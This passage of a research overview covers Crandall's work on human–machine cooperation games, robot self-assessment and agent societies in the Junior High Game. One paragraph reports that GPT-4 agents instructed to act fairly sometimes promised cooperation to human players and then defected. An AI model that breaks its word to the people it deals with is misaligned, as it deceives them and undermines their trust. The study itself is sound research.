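In the third study, the researchers used S# to control a Sawyer robot arm with a gripper and a screen for a face, which they named Tibor. Forty-five people each played 15 rounds with it. The team varied whether Tibor voiced its plans and expectations, and whether it showed "personal touch" through facial expressions, eye movements and remarks about its feelings. In every condition, people could speak to the robot using a fixed list of phrases.

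When Tibor gave no signals, it and its partner cooperated in about 25% of rounds. The rate was more than twice as high in each of the other three conditions. Personal touch raised cooperation even without talk of strategy, though its effect on turn-taking was marginally significant. When Tibor explained its strategy, people's average earnings rose from $0.46 to $0.76 a round and the robot's from $0.76 to $1.04.

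Thirty-six of the 45 people proposed or agreed to taking turns at some point, but only 12 made it their first proposal. Among those who discussed it, 23 of the 28 with a robot that gave signals eventually achieved it, compared with three of the eight with the silent robot. One person refused to hand over the squares when the robot's turn came. Another asked to take turns and followed through, but the robot tried to keep the squares.

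Across all conditions, the robot earned $0.90 a round and its human partners $0.61. S# partly caused this imbalance. Tibor could state its strategy in 22 games, and in 12 of them it proposed that it should always get the squares. People made the same demand in four. A measure of cooperation alone would not show this imbalance, since two players can cooperate often and still divide the money unevenly.

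### Machine identity or machine strategy

People may have cooperated less with Tibor simply because they could see that it was a machine. Crandall had helped study that possibility in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation* (2019), a paper led by Ishowo-Oloko. Whiting and colleagues report that it found people in the prisoner's dilemma were less inclined to cooperate with machines than with other people. Designers therefore face the tradeoff in the title, because disclosing that a machine is a machine can reduce people's cooperation with it.

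The fourth Block Dilemma study separated the partner's identity from its strategy. Ten people played in silence with a human partner who, unknown to them, was choosing the blocks that S# selected. The results were similar to those with the silent robot. These players fought significantly more than ordinary human pairs (p = 0.014) and earned about half as much. The drop in overall cooperation was only marginally significant (p = 0.087). With so few participants, the study cannot rule out some effect of seeing a robot, but it suggests that strategy was the main cause.

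The table shows the most common outcome for each kind of pair.

| | Two people | Two copies of S# | Person and S# |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With communication** | Taking turns | Taking turns | Taking turns |
| **Without communication** | Safe option | Taking turns | Fighting |

The bottom row shows how two strategies that each work well when paired with themselves can fail when paired with each other. Crandall and 22 co-authors, led by Rahwan, wrote *Machine Behaviour*, a 2019 article in *Nature*. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites it for the view that researchers have to study people and machines together, because studying either alone does not reveal how they will behave in combination.

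Whiting and colleagues concluded that a machine has to account for risk and fairness as well as payoff. S# evaluated plans only by how much they could earn, while the silent human pairs gave up money for a safe, fair deal. The researchers expected other algorithms that maximise average payoff to have the same problem, although they had tested only one algorithm in one game.

They saw two ways forward. A machine could predict what people will do and choose the best response. That might mean accepting a poor deal when a better one was within reach, and it requires an accurate model of people. Whiting and colleagues cite Crandall's 2020 article in *Artificial Intelligence*, *When Autonomous Agents Model Other Agents*, on how hard it remains to model people accurately in arbitrary situations. Alternatively, the machine could still use its skill at finding efficient plans, but present them so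 that people see them as fair and achievable.

### Language models as partners

S# chose its messages from a fixed list. Language models can hold an open conversation, and experiments published in 2026 tested whether this ability also helps people cooperate with them.

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and were told that their partner was an AI. These players cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one conversation before each game, and 85% with a conversation before every round. Cooperation with the AI was no lower than with a human partner under the same chat rules.

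The effect is similar in size to the doubling with S#, but GPT-5.2 was a much easier partner. It opened by cooperating in about nine games out of ten or more and rarely defected first, whereas S# often began by asking for more than an equal share. The students who played silently were in Birmingham and those who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, so differences between the two groups could also explain some of the gap.

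People do not necessarily cooperate most with a partner that always cooperates. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 1,152 students in China. Some students played with each other and others with GPT-4 agents, which the researchers had instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents balanced their own interests against the common good, with a slight preference for their own. Players exchanged messages before each of ten rounds and had a new partner in each one.

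Among participants who knew what their partner was, only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did. People cooperated less with the cooperative agents, even though those agents always kept their promises. The fair agents occasionally agreed to cooperate and then defected, mostly to avoid risk or an unequal result.

The apparent conflict with Crandall's emphasis on honesty may reflect a difference between the games. S# met the same partner again, so it could keep its word and punish cheating later. An agent with a new partner in every round cannot punish a partner later, so defecting is its only protection against one it distrusts. Wang and colleagues also point out that the link between broken promises and cooperation is only a correlation, so people may have responded to some other trait of the fair agents.

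## Robots that judge their own ability and agents in simulated societies, 2018–2026

Alongside his experiments with S#, Crandall studied how a robot can judge its own ability. In 2018 the US Office of Naval Research backed a five-year, $7.5 million project on the problem, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Autonomous systems need to predict, monitor, judge their own performance* (2018). The partners were Carnegie Mellon, Brigham Young, Tufts and the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Aaron Steinfeld, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, said that robots were poor at predicting how well they would do a task, sensing whether it was going well, and knowing afterwards whether they had done a good job. The project was called SUCCESS, and BYU's share was about $1.8 million, according to Crandall's curriculum vitae. He led BYU's part and worked on it with Goodrich.

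### Checking a robot's assumptions

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) fully describes the BYU group's method, assumption-alignment tracking (AAT). Any program that controls a robot relies on assumptions. A navigation program, for example, may assume that the robot's sensor can detect nearby obstacles and that a stationary object will stay in the same place on the robot's map. When such assumptions fail, the robot's performance usually drops.

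The designer lists the assumptions and writes a small program, called a checker, for each one. While the robot works, each checker rates its assumption from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A learning model compares the ratings with those from earlier runs, including runs in which something was wrong, and estimates a correction:

predicted performance = correction × performance expected under normal conditions

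Suppose a robot normally places four blocks a minute, but the checkers detect that many of the blocks are out of reach. If the robot worked at half its normal rate in similar past runs, the correction is 0.5 and the predicted rate is two blocks a minute.

Cao and colleagues tested AAT on two simulated robots that had to find their way around and on a real robot that arranged blocks on a table. It predicted performance accurately, even when the researchers changed the conditions partway through a trial. But the checkers take effort that could go into building a better robot, and the model needs examples of things going wrong, which are hard to collect safely. In *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot*, Cao, Crandall and colleagues (2023) worked on using data from safe experiments to detect trouble.

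In *AlegAATr the Bandit*, also from 2023, Pedersen and Crandall used AAT to choose among several behaviours. Their algorithm, AlegAATr, predicts how well each behaviour would do in the current situation and usually picks the best. Unlike S++, which judges its experts mainly by their payoffs, AlegAATr can drop a behaviour as soon as the checkers show that the behaviour's assumptions no longer hold.

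In one test, AlegAATr controlled a simulated robot that had to arrange blocks on a table near a simulated bystander. The robot could move the blocks itself, ask the bystander to fix problems such as overturned blocks, or ask the bystander to do the whole job. Twelve people made the same choices by clicking buttons. When the bystander did whatever the robot asked, AlegAATr finished faster than the people did (p < 0.001), because most people preferred to have the robot do the work. When the bystander only fixed problems or ignored all requests, the difference was not significant. AlegAATr spent about the first 30 seconds asking the unresponsive bystander for help.

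AlegAATr also earned more than S++ in 20-round games among four algorithms (p = 0.004). With 33 human partners in the Block Dilemma, its advantage over S++ was not significant.

In *Automated Feature Engineering for Contextual Bandits via AATention Transfer Learning* (2025), Pedersen and Crandall tried to avoid writing new checkers for every task by training a neural network on the ratings of existing ones. The network then produced ratings for tasks it had not seen. In four of five new settings, including currency trading and the prisoner's dilemma, the results did not differ significantly from those with hand-written checkers. In the fifth, Chicken, they were clearly worse. The best way to cooperate in that version of Chicken is to take turns, and the network's ratings seldom led to turn-taking.

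### The Junior High Game

The network learned from checkers written for the Junior High Game (JHG), which is now the focus of Crandall's research. Jonathan Skaggs, Michael Richards and colleagues introduced the game in 2024 in *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents*, with support from the same Navy grant as AAT. Skaggs, Richards and Ethan Pedersen had earned master's degrees under Crandall and stayed on as his doctoral students.

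The JHG can have any number of players, whereas most of Crandall's earlier games had two. Players can form alliances, shut others out and go to war. Each player tries to become popular. In every round, players divide their tokens between keeping them, giving them to others, and attacking others to take their popularity. Kept tokens also protect against attacks. Tokens from popular players have more effect, so popularity works as both wealth and power. Players can see how popular everyone is, but they see only the tokens they themselves send or receive.

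With the settings of the 2024 paper, and as long as nobody falls to zero, the rules reduce to:

new popularity = 0.8 × old popularity + 0.2 × the round's gains and losses

If a player with a popularity of 100 keeps all its tokens, they count as a gain of 95. If it gives them all away, they are worth 130 to whoever receives them. If it uses them all to attack a player who has kept no tokens, the attacker gains 160 and the victim loses 160.

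In this example round, four players all start at 100.

| Player | Move | Gains and losses | New popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Gives everything to Ben | 130 − 160 = −30 | 74 |
| Ben | Gives everything to Ann | 130 | 106 |
| Cal | Keeps everything | 95 | 99 |
| Dee | Attacks Ann with everything | 160 | 112 |

Dee does best, but Ann and Ben can strike back together in the next round. If Dee had attacked Cal, the tokens Cal kept would have blocked the attack completely, and Dee would have fallen to 80. If all four had given away all their tokens and received as much in return, each would have gained 6%, and they could have repeated this every round.

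In one game among seven experienced players, two separate trading groups had formed by round 9. A member of the smaller group attacked the larger one in round 13, and by round 17 the larger group had left the smaller one powerless. Members of the larger group then fell out with each other.

### How a CAB agent plays

Skaggs and colleagues also designed an agent for the game, called CAB for "community-aware behavior". It decides what to do with its tokens in three steps:

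1. It sorts the players into groups, using the record of who has helped or harmed whom.
2. It considers changes to its own group, such as adding or dropping a member, joining another group or merging with one. It scores each option on how well the group holds together, how strong it is, how prominent the agent would be in it, how much its members give to the agent, and how well they repay each other.
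3. It keeps some tokens for defence, decides whether to attack anyone, and gives the rest to members of its chosen group, taking into account how well they have repaid gifts. An attack may be revenge, a defence of a friend or unprovoked.

Thirty parameters control these steps. The 2024 agents had separate values of each parameter for when they were poor, middling and rich, making 90 values in all. The researchers set these values by simulated evolution over 200 generations, keeping and recombining the agents that did best.

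They then had 24 experienced people play 18 games with CAB agents, in groups of eight. The people ended slightly more popular than the agents on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.132). People used about 8% of their tokens to attack and kept 16%, while CAB agents almost never attacked and kept 37%. Societies with more CAB agents tended to be richer and more equal. But the agents did not help their friends fight off attackers, and they ignored allies who were becoming dangerously strong.

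To test this weakness, the researchers created Conspiring Autonomous Thieves (CATs). A CAT keeps all its tokens in the first round so that other CATs can recognize it. The CATs then jointly attack the weakest player outside their group. Two CATs played against eight CAB agents for 30 rounds, and the table shows the average popularity at the end.

| How the CAB agents got their parameters | CAB agents | CATs |
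|---|---|---|
| Evolved without CATs | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolved with CATs | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Set by hand to defend friends | 262.4 | 13.2 |

The agents that evolved alongside CATs learned to keep all their tokens, which protected them but made nobody richer. A player who starts at 100 and keeps everything for 30 rounds ends with about 74, close to these agents' average.

The hand-set agents show that CAB can represent a good defence. But when the researchers started evolution from those parameters, the agents lost the ability to defeat CATs, even when CATs were present in training. Evolution selected agents for their own popularity, which made them less likely to attack anyone, including thieves.

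### Fitting agents to human play

Those evolved agents did not play like people, so they were poor stand-ins for people in simulations. In *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics*, Skaggs and Crandall (2026) instead fitted CAB's 30 parameters to human play and called the result hCAB.

They had 335 records, each covering one person's play in one game, and looked for 100 parameter sets that would together cover the different ways people play. They began with random sets and compared the actions each set would have produced in each round with what each person did. In every generation they kept a core of sets that included, for every record, one that matched it about as well as any set available. They bred new sets from the old ones, favouring those that matched many people. The final 100 include more copies of the sets that matched the most records.

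Skaggs and Crandall then compared simulated societies with 15 all-human games that they had left out of the fitting. Across eleven measures, including inequality and how often players returned favours, hCAB societies did not differ significantly from human ones (p = 0.486). Five alternatives all differed significantly (p < 0.001), including CAB agents fitted to average human behaviour and agents based on tit-for-tat. With only 15 human games, the test could have missed real differences between hCAB and human societies. One visible difference was that people changed their allocations more from round to round than hCAB agents did.

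Eight experienced players also tried to tell hCAB agents from people. Each game had four agents and four people, so each player judged four agents and three people. The players were right 56.7% of the time. Skaggs and Crandall compare this with a chance rate of 57.1%, the score a player would get by calling everyone a bot. A player who assigned four "bot" and three "human" labels at random would average about 51%. The participants may therefore have noticed something, but the study is too small to tell. The data used for fitting also came from groups of at most 12 players, and people from other cultures might play differently.

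### Why exploiters persist

In *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, Skaggs and Crandall (2026) asked which strategies would last if successful ones spread through a society. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had asked the same question about the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation based on reciprocity could survive. In the JHG, which strategies lasted depended on how much the players knew about each other.

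Keeping every token beat all the other strategies when players could react only to the society's overall behaviour. When players could track their dealings with each partner, they could repay gifts and punish attacks, and cooperation became stable. A "parasite" strategy, which attacks one weak player until there is little left to take and then moves on to another, also became stable, settling at 30–40% of the population. Mixed societies that started without parasites became cooperative.

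When players could also see how others treated each other, cooperation became the norm, but players often still benefited from occasionally exploiting weaker ones, depending on the norms the society started with. Societies dominated by exploiters were often the most productive. Skaggs and Crandall simulated only the strategies they had listed, so another strategy might still drive the exploiters out.

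### Simulated governments

In human societies, institutions often restrain exploiters. In *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*, Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026) added governments to the JHG, treating popularity as wealth. Danny Cowser and Daniel Nielson, political scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, worked with Richards and Crandall on the study.

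The government is also a player in the game. It collects tokens as taxes and uses its tokens to defend itself, punish tax evaders or attackers, and give wealth back to citizens. The other 20 players are hCAB agents, but in some simulations four CATs replace some of them. Richards and colleagues used simulated evolution to find the best government for each of several goals, such as raising average wealth or reducing inequality.

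One starting point roughly matched the distribution of wealth in Great Britain, with a Gini index of 0.59. The index measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). When the search gave equal weight to wealth and equality, it selected a government that used a flat tax and returned wealth according to merit. After 30 rounds, the Gini index had fallen to about 0.20, and total wealth was 38% higher than in the same society without a government. Because the search selected this government for those two results, they show what is possible in the model rather than what a typical government would achieve.

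The best government was different under other starting conditions. When all citizens began with equal wealth, the governments that were best for them held 3% of the wealth or less. When a fifth of the players were CATs, the best governments held about 30% and used that power to crush the thieves early.

In the unequal society, players who started out wealthy did worse under the balanced government than under none. Fourteen of the 20 players could gain from it, but the six richest started with over 76% of the wealth. The researchers therefore ran longer games in which players could join one of two institutions or neither. One returned wealth by merit, and the other in proportion to the fees each member had paid. About 70% of poorer players chose the merit-based institution, but it held an average of only 3.8% of society's wealth over the game, compared with 13.9% for the other, which had richer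 members. Inequality still rose to 0.64, compared with 0.72 without institutions.

Richards and colleagues compare the model's results with political and economic theories, and where the two disagree, they ask whether the model or the theory needs to change. They do not claim that the model predicts real-world outcomes. In their simulations, for instance, inequality always slows growth, while some economists argue that it can speed growth in poor countries. The researchers suggest that this effect may be absent from the model because everyone in it is equally good at trading. They also let agents shift towards whichever parameter sets earned the most in each situation, so these agents follow the human data less closely than the original hCAB agents do.

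They chose hCAB agents over language models partly because they considered language models poorly suited to numerical tasks such as optimising economic outcomes. They cite two papers from 2025 to support this, so the judgment may not hold for newer models.

### Learning to fight off thieves

A government can defeat CATs, but the 2024 agents could not learn to do so by themselves. In *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, Kretchmer and Crandall tried three remedies, including a "fear" score and chat. The fear score rises when another group is aggressive, large or growing fast, or when other agents say they are afraid of it. Chat, a form of cheap talk, let agents invite others to join a group, announce attacks and accuse players.

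The third was a change in training companions. In the original method, each agent evolved by playing with others drawn at random from the population. Kretchmer and Crandall also tried training an agent only with copies of itself, or with an equal mix of copies and randomly drawn agents. Two CATs took part in every training game.

The table gives the agents' average popularity after games of eight agents against two CATs.

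| | Random companions | Half copies | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither fear nor chat** | 81 | 136 | 149 |
| **Fear only** | 73 | 135 | 147 |
| **Chat only** | 85 | 153 | 181 |
| **Fear and chat** | 96 | 160 | 176 |

The companions an agent trained with mattered most. Chat also helped, while fear alone made no significant difference. Training with copies of itself probably works because when the agent defends its friends, they also defend it. Among random companions, it may end up fighting alone and be worse off for it.

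Popularity is a better measure here than the number of CATs defeated, because every version, including agents that mostly just kept their tokens, reduced at least 93% of the CATs to almost nothing. These newer CATs were probably easier to beat by defence alone than the 2024 CATs, because they spent everything on attacks after the first round, while the 2024 CATs kept the tokens they did not need.

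The agents trained with copies also cooperated well when there were no thieves. Without fear or chat, they averaged 283 among themselves, compared with 123 for those trained with random companions. They did less well in mixed games with hCAB agents, averaging 200 to the hCAB agents' 321. In some of these games, a few hCAB agents grew powerful and wiped out the others. Chat nearly closed the gap, with the trained agents averaging 230 and the hCAB agents 244. Kretchmer and Crandall had designed the fear score to stop any group from growing that strong, but the agents did not learn to use it that way. The two researchers suggest including hCAB agents in training, so that agents also learn to deal with players who become dangerous only after they gain power.
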